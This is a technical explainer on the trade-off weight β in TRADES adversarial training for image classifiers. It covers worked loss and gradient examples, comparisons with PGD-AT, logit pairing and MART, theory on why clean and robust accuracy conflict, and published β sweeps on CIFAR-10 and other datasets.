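At β = 0 the second term disappears and TRADES becomes ordinary training. As β grows, the loss penalizes any difference between clean and attacked predictions more heavily, and a network can always avoid this penalty by ignoring its input. In the striped example, Zhang and colleagues note that the solution approaches the classifier that follows the stripes as λ goes to infinity, and a constant classifier as λ goes to 0.

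The constant solution also limits how large the second term can be. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a clean cross-entropy of ln 10, about 2.30, and a divergence of zero, so its loss is 2.30 at every β. The best network at a given β has a loss no higher than this, so its average worst-case divergence is at most 2.30/β, which is 0.38 at β = 6 and 0.023 at β = 100.

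A very large β forces a constant classifier in the striped example, because neighbouring stripes touch and the balls overlap all along the line, but it does not do so on every dataset. If images of different classes were always more than 2ε apart, a classifier could be correct and fully confident throughout every ball. Both loss terms would then be close to zero, and raising β would not reduce accuracy.

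### One image at beta 1 and beta 6

Suppose a network assigns a clean image probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for three classes, and the first class is correct. The attack changes these to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), so the network misclassifies the image. The clean cross-entropy is −ln 0.7 = 0.357. The KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.208.

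A loss term influences training through its gradients, so its size is a poor guide to its influence. The simplest gradients to compute are those with respect to the network's raw class scores for the clean and attacked images. The gradient of the clean cross-entropy with respect to the clean scores is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The gradient of the divergence is q − p = (−0.3, 0.3, 0) with respect to the attacked scores and (0.246, −0.225, −0.021) with respect to the clean scores.

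| | β = 1 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cross-entropy | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| β × divergence | 0.208 | 1.251 |
| Total loss | 0.565 | 1.608 |
| Gradient length, clean cross-entropy | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Gradient length, β × divergence | 0.54 | 3.24 |
| Push on the correct class's clean score | +0.05 | −1.17 |

At β = 1, the divergence term contributes less to the loss than the clean cross-entropy does, but its gradient is already larger. At β = 6, its gradient norm is almost nine times that of the clean cross-entropy.

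The last row of the table shows how this can hurt clean accuracy. The divergence falls as the two predictions get closer, so minimizing it raises the correct class's score on the attacked image and lowers it on the clean one. Minimizing the clean cross-entropy raises the clean score. For this image, the two effects on the clean score cancel at a β of about 1.2, and above that the update makes the network less confident in a correct answer. The actual effect on a network is less direct because both images pass through the same parameters.

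If the attack barely changes the prediction, the divergence term has almost no gradient, even at β = 6. The balance between the two loss terms therefore varies between images and during training. Li and colleagues tracked the gradients batch by batch in a CIFAR-100 run at β = 3. The divergence gradient spiked in the same batches as the gradient of the full loss, while the clean cross-entropy gradient stayed fairly steady. They chose this run because it was unstable, so the spikes are not typical of TRADES.

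Two details of the code also affect what a given β means:

- **Direction of the divergence.** KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) generally differ, and for this image they are 0.208 and 0.234. Torchattacks, a library of attack code, measures the divergence from the clean prediction, as in the formula above. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, write the two predictions in the opposite order. The original paper allows either.
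- **Averaging.** The TRADES algorithm adds up the divergence over classes and averages over images. The default setting of PyTorch's *KLDivLoss*, a standard function for computing it, averages over classes as well. That divides the term by 10 on CIFAR-10 and by 100 on CIFAR-100, so a nominal β of 6 acts like 0.6 or 0.06.

### Why PGD-AT is not TRADES at some beta

PGD-AT minimises the cross-entropy between the attacked prediction and the true label, with no separate clean term and no trade-off weight. For the image above, its loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.916, and its gradient with respect to the attacked scores is (−0.6, 0.5, 0.1). The TRADES gradient with respect to the same scores is β × (−0.3, 0.3, 0). No β makes the two gradients equal, because the third entry is always 0 for TRADES and is 0.1 for PGD-AT.

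PGD-AT trains the network's prediction on an attacked image to match the label, while the second term of TRADES trains it to match the prediction on the clean image, even if that prediction is wrong. If the network classifies a clean picture of a cat as a dog, the second term is smaller when the network also predicts "dog" under attack, and only the clean term pushes the network towards "cat".

TRADES at β = 1 has the same loss as PGD-AT when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1 on the clean image. The clean cross-entropy is then zero, and KL(p ‖ q) reduces to −ln q for the correct class, which is the PGD-AT loss. The two losses differ on images where the network is less certain. At a fixed training radius, an experimenter can train a series of TRADES networks by varying β, but PGD-AT has no such setting.

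### Other losses with a constant

The oldest of these losses mixes clean and attacked images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained on

α · clean cross-entropy + (1 − α) · attacked cross-entropy

with attacks from the single-step FGSM. They used α = 0.5 throughout, and explained that their first guess worked well enough that they did not explore further. A larger α means less emphasis on robustness, the reverse of β. At α = 1 the loss is ordinary training, and at α = 0 it is training on attacked images alone, which is PGD-AT if the attack is PGD.

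For small L-infinity attacks, the effect of α follows from the gradient penalty that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived. The penalty has weight (1 − α)ε, which is ε/2 when the clean and attacked losses are mixed equally. Halving the attacked loss's share, 1 − α, therefore has about the same effect as halving the training radius ε.

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) kept the cross-entropy on both clean and attacked images and added λ times an L2 loss between the two sets of logits (raw class scores), so a larger λ means more pairing. They used a weight of 1 on MNIST and 0.5 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where weights above 2 gave no benefit over adversarial training without pairing. When Zhang and colleagues restate this loss, they divide the pairing term by λ, so a larger λ means less pairing.

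On ImageNet, logit pairing raised accuracy under Kannan and colleagues' white-box attacks from 3.9% to 27.9%. This gain is not good evidence of robustness, because such methods can fool gradient-based attacks (*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, 2018). Li and colleagues say logit pairing was abandoned for this reason, and point out that the TRADES loss resembles it.

MART, the method of Wang and colleagues, gives extra weight to images that the network gets wrong even without an attack. It grew out of an experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained a small network with PGD-AT, collected the 13% of training images that it misclassified, and retrained it without attacking those images. Robustness fell sharply. When they instead spared an equal number of correctly classified images, it fell only slightly. The MART loss is

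BCE(q, y) + λ · KL(p ‖ q) · (1 − p_y)

where p_y is the clean probability of the correct class. BCE stands for boosted cross-entropy, which is the usual cross-entropy on the attacked image plus −ln(1 − the highest probability of any wrong class). The factor 1 − p_y is 0.9 for an image whose correct class gets a probability of 0.1, and 0.05 for one whose correct class gets 0.95. MART's attack maximises cross-entropy with the label, as in PGD-AT.

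Wang and colleagues set λ, the trade-off weight in the MART loss, to 5 or 6. The same weight is written as β in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) and as γ in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021). Setting λ to zero leaves a variant of PGD-AT, so no value of λ gives ordinary, non-adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues found that testing MART networks with weak attacks can overestimate their robustness.

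The image with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) shows how much the effects of the constants differ. For logit pairing, the table uses the logarithms of these probabilities as the logits and a squared distance as the pairing loss.

| Loss | Terms without the constant | Term that the constant multiplies | Their values |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Clean cross-entropy | KL divergence | 0.36 and 0.21 |
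| Logit pairing | Clean and attacked cross-entropy | Squared distance between logits | 1.27 and 1.15 |
| MART | Boosted cross-entropy on the attacked image | KL divergence × (1 − p_y) | 1.61 and 0.06 |

With the constant at 6 in all three losses, the weighted term is 3.5 times as large as the rest of the loss in TRADES, 5.4 times in logit pairing and 0.23 times in MART. Setting both TRADES and MART to 6 therefore does not give a matched comparison, and MART would need a constant of about 90 to reach the TRADES ratio on this image. The ratios differ between images, so there is no fixed conversion between the constants. Even equal ratios would not mean equal emphasis on robustness, because the unweighted part of MART already trains the network to resist attacks, while that of TRADES trains only for clean accuracy.

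## Why clean and robust accuracy conflict, and when they need not

Putting more weight on robustness usually lowers clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They trained one set of networks only on adversarial images and another on equal parts clean and adversarial images, then tested each network at the perturbation radius used to train it. Standard training gave 92.20% clean accuracy.

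| Radius | Half clean, half attacked: clean / robust | Attacked only: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 4/255 | 88.27% / 55.60% | 86.54% / 57.79% |
| L-infinity 8/255 | 84.72% / 37.56% | 79.57% / 41.93% |
| L2 0.31 | 88.95% / 67.29% | 88.38% / 68.69% |
| L2 1.25 | 81.74% / 34.45% | 75.75% / 39.76% |

At the two larger radii, dropping the clean images lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 6 points and raised robust accuracy by 4 to 5 points. At the smaller radii, robust accuracy rose by more than clean accuracy fell. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of clean accuracy comes from the data, from having too few training images or from the training methods.

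### A task in which no classifier can have both

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which the data make the conflict unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus normal noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 3/√d, or 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that ignores the weak features can be at most 95% accurate.

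An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature by that much against the label. This changes each weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and a classifier that relies on their average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The attacker cannot flip the sign of the strong feature, because that takes a shift of more than 1.

The same attack limits every classifier. Let u be a classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right, and v its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ means that

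p·u + (1 − p)·v ≤ δ

After the attack, an input with a correct strong feature looks exactly like a clean input of the other class with a wrong strong feature. The classifier gets the attacked input right only when it would get that clean input wrong, which happens at rate v. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked inputs with a wrong strong feature right at rate u. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most p·v + (1 − p)·u, and since p is at least 1/2,

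robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) · δ

For p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points. On CIFAR-10 the trade-off was much closer to one point for one point, so this task proves that a conflict can exist but is a poor guide to how large it is on images.

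The limit also depends on which features the attacker can change. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) extended the theorem to an attacker who cannot change some features, and found that protecting even fairly few of them raised the achievable robust accuracy.

### The same task under L2

A shift of 2η in each of the d weak features has an L2 length of 2η√d. With η = 3/√d, this length is 6 for any d, while the L-infinity size is 6/√d, which shrinks as d grows. Changing the sign of the strong feature takes a little more than 1 in either norm. The easier target is therefore the weak features under L-infinity and the strong feature under L2.

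| Classifier, with d = 10,000 | Clean | L-infinity 0.01 | L-infinity 0.06 | L2 0.5 | L2 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Average of weak features | 99.9% | 97.7% | 0.1% | 99.4% | 93.3% |

The averaging classifier is the more accurate of the two. It is also more robust at every L2 budget, but under L-infinity it is more robust only up to a budget of about 0.0135. Whether a developer has to choose between accuracy and robustness here therefore depends on both the norm and the budget.

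The result is similar when each class is a normal distribution. Suppose two equally common classes have centres μ and −μ and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every feature. A linear classifier through the origin with weights w then has a robust accuracy of

Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖\*) / ‖w‖₂)

where Φ is the normal distribution function and ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. Under L2, the attack subtracts ε from w·μ/‖w‖₂ for every w, so the weights that are best for clean accuracy are also best for robust accuracy. Under L-infinity, the best robust weights come from reducing the size of each entry of μ by ε, and any feature whose entry is smaller than ε gets no weight. This costs clean accuracy unless the nonzero entries of μ all have the same size.

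Unequal class sizes cause a conflict even under L2. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) found that, for Gaussian classes whose distributions are known exactly, the conflict grows with the imbalance. For example, suppose that 90% of one-dimensional inputs come from a class centred at −2 and 10% from a class centred at +2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold that gives the best clean accuracy is (ln 9)/4 ≈ 0.55. An attacker who can shift each input by up to 1 effectively moves the centres to −1 and +1, so the best threshold for robust accuracy is (ln 9)/2 ≈ 1.10. Using this higher threshold lowers clean accuracy from 98.8% to 98.1% and raises robust accuracy from 91.3% to 93.0%. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are equally common, so imbalance can't explain a conflict there.

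### Separated image classes

The classes in these tasks overlap because the features are noisy. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes do not overlap. For every image in four datasets, they measured the L-infinity distance to the nearest training image of a different class. If that distance is always at least 2ε, the balls of radius ε around images of different classes do not overlap.

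| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Restricted ImageNet merges some similar ImageNet classes into a few broad ones. The distances for Restricted ImageNet and SVHN leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. The margin is smallest on SVHN, where the classes are about 1.5 times as far apart as they need to be, compared with 3.4 times on CIFAR-10.

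Yang and colleagues then proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate even under attacks of size r. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An image of class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. An attack of size r changes each distance by at most r, so y is still at least as close as any other class. The proof works for any norm.

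This only partly answers Tsipras and colleagues. Their theorem does not apply to separated classes, but they had anticipated that objection. They wrote that even if a perfect classifier exists for a benchmark, networks may get their accuracy from features that an attacker can manipulate, and robust training would stop networks from using those features.

Building the perfect classifier also requires knowing every possible image of each class, and a developer has only a sample. The measurements show that test images are far from training images of other classes, but not that they are close to training images of their own class, so they don't provide a way to label new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proved that, for any size of training set, there are families of tasks in which a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists and one that is accurate on clean images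 is easy to learn, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy.

The separation between existing images is also weak evidence of how people see the images in between. The human study described earlier found that some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer show their original class, so the original label is not always right throughout the ball.

The L-infinity distances also don't show whether CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart for an L2 budget of 0.5, which requires a separation of 1.0. Because the L2 norm is never smaller than the L-infinity norm, they guarantee an L2 separation of only 0.212. The true L2 distances are probably much larger, and the same nearest-neighbour search can measure them.

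### Too little training data

Networks can reach high clean and robust accuracy together on their training images. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a PGD-AT network correctly classified 99.8% of its training images when they were clean and 93.5% under a ten-step PGD attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. Most of the errors on test images, both clean and under attack, are therefore failures to generalise.

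Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* how training on perturbed examples can make predictions on clean inputs worse, even when every added example is labeled correctly. They studied linear regression with no noise, more parameters than data points, and a true linear function that is perfectly accurate and robust. Training picks the weights with the smallest L2 norm among all those that fit the data.

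Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). The smallest weights that fit are (0, 0, 1), which are wrong only in the first entry. Adding the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1, changes the smallest weights that fit to (0.5, 0.5, 1). This halves the error in the first entry but makes the second entry, which was right, wrong.

Whether the added point hurts accuracy depends on how much each input feature varies. If the features are uncorrelated and average zero, and the first two have variances of 1 and 5, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 1.5. The error would fall if the second variance were less than three times the first. The added point also does no harm if the data determine all the weights, so enough data removes the conflict in this setting.

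Raghunathan and colleagues also analysed robust self-training, which uses unlabelled inputs to keep the robust model's predictions close to those of an ordinarily trained model. They proved that in noiseless linear regression this method improves robustness without raising the error on clean inputs. On CIFAR-10 with extra unlabelled images, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training for every number of labelled examples they tried, and helped most when labelled data were scarce. Because the method uses extra images, comparing it with a method that lacks them does not isolate the effect of the loss.

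### The linear result on very weak regularisation

For some linear classifiers, the best setting of a robustness penalty is close to zero. In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) studied linear classifiers trained on perfectly separable data to minimise the average classification loss plus λ‖w‖. As λ shrinks towards zero, the direction of the weights approaches that of the most robust classifier, the one that withstands the largest attack on every training example.

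Scaling up the weights of a classifier that separates the data always lowers the loss, and a small penalty coefficient λ lets them grow large. The loss then depends almost entirely on the training examples closest to the boundary, and training moves the boundary as far from them as it can. The norm in the penalty determines how that distance is measured. An L1 penalty gives the classifier most robust to L-infinity attacks, and an L2 penalty gives the one most robust to L2 attacks. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues later showed in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) that the choice of optimiser or architecture can also significantly affect the robustness of adversarially trained models.

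In the linear case, a smaller regularisation coefficient improves robustness. Faghri and colleagues tested whether this also holds for TRADES on CIFAR-10, with equal training and test budgets, and found that robustness got worse as they reduced the coefficient. They hypothesise that a smaller coefficient should improve robustness given enough model capacity and training.

Capacity may not be the whole explanation. The linear result concerns robustness around the training examples, but Yang and colleagues' networks were already highly robust there and still failed on test images. The TRADES penalty also differs from a norm of the weights, because it measures how much an attack of one fixed size changes the prediction. The linear result is therefore no reason to choose a very small β for a deep network.

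### Can both accuracies rise together?

Some newer methods aim to raise both clean and robust accuracy. When judging them, it helps to distinguish a move along the trade-off curve from an outward shift of the curve. *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) defines an architecture's curve as the pairs of clean and adversarial loss for which no other parameters improve one loss without worsening the other, and traces it by varying the weight between the two losses. If a new method beats an old one on both measures, the old result was not the best attainable, but the new method may not win at every weight, and the old one might match it at another weight.

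In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied images that a network classifies correctly but can be made to misclassify by an attack of only 0.8/255. Training with weaker attacks on these images hardly changed robust accuracy but could improve clean accuracy, so their method, RAAT, uses weaker attacks on them. RAAT also makes two randomly altered copies of each image and adds a loss term that trains the network's prediction for a blend of the two attacked copies to match the blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies.

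The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, averaged over three runs. ResNet-18 is a fairly small network, and WideResNet-28-10 is larger. Cons-AT is an earlier method that trains a network to make similar predictions for attacked versions of two altered copies of the same image.

| Method | ResNet-18: clean / AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10: clean / AutoAttack |
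|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.92% / 46.74% | 87.49% / 50.96% |
| TRADES | 79.67% / 47.62% | 85.35% / 51.88% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% / 47.72% | 86.90% / 50.83% |
| RAAT | 83.69% / 47.94% | 87.54% / 51.76% |

On ResNet-18, RAAT beats PGD-AT by 0.77 points of clean accuracy and 1.20 points of robust accuracy. This is a real improvement on both measures, since PGD-AT has no weight that could trade one for the other. RAAT leads Cons-AT by only 0.27 and 0.22 points, about the size of the reported variation between runs. On the larger network, RAAT has 2.19 points more clean accuracy than TRADES and 0.12 points less robust accuracy, a difference that another choice of β might produce. On Tiny-ImageNet, the larger RAAT network has 1.82 points less clean accuracy than TRADES and 1.28 points more robust accuracy.

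Wang, Ye and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, a stronger existing method, and raised its clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. These results support a small outward shift of the trade-off curve near the settings tested. The main comparison has only one setting per method, so it can't show whether the whole curve moved.

Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, was simpler and had a larger effect in some of Yang and colleagues' experiments. With β unchanged at 3, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES on SVHN from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. With PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.69 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.44 points. The researchers measured robustness with ten-step PGD, so the gains under AutoAttack may differ.

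In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) took networks pretrained on ImageNet and adversarially trained only the roughly 5% of parameters with the largest gradients under attack. On CIFAR-10 with the vision transformer ViT-B, their method beat LoRA, a common way to fine-tune with few trainable parameters, by 3.04 points in clean accuracy and 2.83 points in accuracy under PGD attack. It also had higher robust accuracy than adversarially training all the parameters.

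They argue that robustness depends on a small set of parameters, so leaving the rest unchanged protects clean accuracy. Their own test gives this only limited support, because the selected parameters also matter for clean accuracy. Setting these parameters, 5% of the total, to zero in an adversarially trained network reduced robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70% and clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%.

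### What to expect from more data and larger networks

The explanations make different predictions about scale. Some of the entries below follow from the assumptions of each theory rather than from experiments.

| Explanation | More training data | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Weak features that an attacker can reverse | The conflict remains, even with unlimited data | The conflict remains, because the limit applies to every classifier |
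| Gaussian classes of unequal size | The conflict remains | The conflict remains |
| Separated classes | Both accuracies can approach 100%, at an unknown rate | Helps if the network was too small to represent the robust classifier |
| Too little data | The conflict shrinks and eventually disappears | May not help, because more parameters leave more for the data to determine |

Studies differ on how the amount of training data affects the conflict. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found, most clearly on MNIST, that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images and reduced it when there were many. With very little data, resistance to small input changes can help a network generalise. With more data, an ordinary network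 can learn weak features that a robust one cannot use. Both effects could occur on the same dataset at different training set sizes.

Larger networks improve both clean and robust accuracy in the *Robust Alignment* experiments. Moving from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-28-10 raised PGD-AT's clean accuracy by 4.57 points and its AutoAttack accuracy by 4.22 points. These gains are several times those from switching to RAAT on the smaller network. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy only 1.1 points below that of the ordinarily trained network described at the start, although the two differ in more than their training loss. The amount of clean accuracy lost in exchange for robustness on CIFAR-10 is therefore not fixed, and a developer who changes the network or the amount of data should measure again how much a given β lowers clean accuracy.

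## Varying the weight and reading the accuracy curve

To find out how much clean accuracy is lost at a given β, a developer trains the same network several times, changing only β, and measures clean and robust accuracy each time. Plotting robust accuracy against clean accuracy gives the accuracy curve. Its slope shows how many points of robust accuracy are gained for each point of clean accuracy lost.

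### The original TRADES sweep

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β, with an L-infinity radius of 0.031, and tested each network with 20 steps of PGD. AutoAttack would give lower robust accuracy, so the sweep is now mainly of historical interest, but it still shows the curve's shape clearly.

| β | Clean | Robust | Exchange rate from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
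| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.3 |

The table omits β = 0.6 and 0.8, where clean accuracy changed too little to give a meaningful rate of robust points gained per clean point lost. As β rises from 0.1 to 1, robust accuracy rises by 18.2 points and clean accuracy falls by 4.3. From 1 to 5, robust accuracy rises by 6.0 points and clean accuracy falls by 5.3. The last step, from 4 to 5, adds only 0.4 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2. The reported spreads of robust accuracy at β = 4 and 5 are ±0.19 and ±0.33, so the gain could be chance, but the loss in clean accuracy is well outside the spread.

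Six of the ten β values in the sweep are 1 or lower, and robust accuracy was still rising at the highest value. Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 and β = 6 for their main experiments, but the sweep did not include 6.

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65% across the same ten values of the weight, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.41% to 99.16%. That is a gain of about 18 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, a much better trade than on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues think the difference is probably due to MNIST being an easier task.

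The TRADES paper also describes the method as "not very sensitive" to the weight and recommends values from 1 to 10. This holds on MNIST, where neither natural nor robust accuracy changes by more than 0.9 points between β = 1 and 5. On CIFAR-10, each accuracy changes by more than five points over the same range, and many published methods differ by less than that. Only the sum of the two accuracies is stable, staying between 131.7 and 133.5.

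Raising β from 1 to 6 lowered the larger WideResNet-34-10's clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised its robust accuracy from 49.14% to 56.61%. It gained 2.0 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, compared with 1.1 for ResNet-18 between β = 1 and 5.

This pair helps show how much of the TRADES network's lead over PGD-AT comes from the method and how much from the weight, which the leaderboard leaves unclear. In the same test, the PGD-AT network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy of TRADES is 9.6 points higher at β = 6 but only 2.1 points higher at β = 1, where its clean accuracy is also 1.3 points higher. Most of the lead therefore depends on the weight, and even the 2.1 points may come partly from other training settings.

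The attack used for scoring can reverse the ranking of two weights. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, under which the β = 1 network kept 84.03% accuracy and the β = 6 network 81.24%. Both figures are within five points of each network's clean accuracy, so the attack hardly worked, and the network with the higher clean accuracy came out ahead. A sweep scored with a weak attack will therefore favour small weights. TRADES networks trained at a small β can also show false robustness.

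### Sweeps on other networks and losses

In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) ran a sweep on ResNet-10 (4.9 million parameters), testing at 8/255 with 20 steps of PGD. They did so because they believed the original sweep had covered only larger models such as WideResNet, although it had used ResNet-18.

| β | Clean | Robust |
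|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.64% | 16.52% |
| 1 | 83.69% | 35.27% |
| 3 | 80.20% | 42.53% |
| 5 | 78.39% | 44.40% |
| 7 | 76.74% | 45.04% |
| 9 | 75.61% | 45.38% |
| 11 | 74.46% | 44.86% |
| 13 | 73.46% | 45.09% |
| 15 | 72.80% | 44.80% |

Ma and colleagues chose β = 9 because it gave the highest robust accuracy. That accuracy was 0.34 points higher than at β = 7, but they don't report how much results vary between runs. Robust accuracy dips at β = 11 and rises again at 13, which suggests random variation of at least a few tenths of a point. The network at β = 7 may therefore be just as robust, and its clean accuracy is 1.1 points higher. The networks above β = 9 have lower clean and robust accuracy than the one at β = 9, so there is no reason to choose them.

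A sweep of "β" may also concern a different constant altogether. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, add a term to PGD-AT or TRADES that rewards a large gap between the probability of the correct class and those of the other classes. They call the weight of this new term β and write the TRADES weight as 1/λ. Their sweeps use WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, with three seeds per setting. The results for PGD-AT with the added term are:

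| Weight of the added term | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.75% | 56.77% | 57.07% | 53.16% |
| 2 | 86.52% | 56.84% | 57.19% | 53.44% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 56.78% | 57.49% | 53.57% |
| 4 | 85.78% | 56.69% | 57.49% | 53.39% |
| 5 | 85.59% | 56.37% | 57.81% | 52.73% |

The network's accuracy is highest at a weight of 2 under PGD, 5 under the Carlini–Wagner loss and 3 under AutoAttack. A weight of 5 gives the lowest accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack. Of the three attacks, AutoAttack gives the lowest accuracy figures, so the choice of weight should be based on its results.

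When Fakorede and colleagues added the same term to TRADES, raising the term's weight from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points, and AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 53.43% and 54.21%. Without the term, their TRADES network had 84.70% clean accuracy and 53.07% AutoAttack accuracy, so even a weight of 1 improved both. The term's weight therefore has little effect on the balance between clean and robust accuracy, but this does not show that the TRADES weight can be set carelessly.

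Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, show what can happen at the far end of a sweep over the trade-off weight β. They train a network for random smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of each image. Their loss is cross-entropy plus β times a KL penalty on differences between predictions under different kinds of noise. They measure robustness by the average certified radius, which counts a misclassified image as zero.

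| β | Clean | Average certified L2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0% | 0.570 |
| 4 | 58.2% | 0.749 |
| 10 | 55.2% | 0.741 |
| 20 | 51.6% | 0.751 |
| 24 | 9.4% | 0.215 |

As β rises from 4 to 20, clean accuracy falls by 6.6 points and the radius does not grow. At β = 24, the network collapses to 9.4% accuracy, about chance for ten classes. This suggests that it gives every image the same output, which makes the KL penalty zero.

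The reported average radius of 0.215 supports this explanation. With the usual 100,000 noisy copies per image and a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, noise with a standard deviation of 0.60 can certify a radius of at most about 2.29. If 9.4% of the images get that maximum and the rest get zero, the average is 0.215.

### When the best weight moves

The exchange rate does not consistently rise or fall with network size in these sweeps. From β = 1 to β = 5, it averages 1.7 for ResNet-10 and 1.1 for ResNet-18. From β = 1 to β = 6, it averages 2.0 for WideResNet-34-10. The sum of clean and robust accuracy peaks at β = 5 for ResNet-10 and at β = 3 for ResNet-18, so the smaller network may need a larger weight. But Ma and colleagues trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), while Zhang and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 for 100, so size is not the only difference.

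A larger β may suit datasets with more classes. At the TRADES optimum, the average divergence is at most ln 10/β = 2.30/β for ten classes and ln 100/β = 4.61/β for a hundred, so keeping the same limit on CIFAR-100 would take twice the β used for ten classes. The actual divergence may not scale the same way as this upper limit.

Ma and colleagues reused β = 9 on CIFAR-100 without a new sweep, and their results fit this expectation. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, TRADES at β = 9 had 1.2 points more robust accuracy than PGD-AT and 4.6 points less clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, it had 5.4 points more robust accuracy and only 1.5 points less clean accuracy. The networks differed too, which may account for part of the difference between the datasets. Code that averages the divergence over classes would also distort such a comparison.

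Some researchers don't adjust the weight for the number of classes. *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses β = 4 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and β = 3 on SVHN. Its loss has the same structure as TRADES but compares predictions on altered internal features of the clean and attacked images. As β increased on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose and clean accuracy fell, which is the usual pattern.

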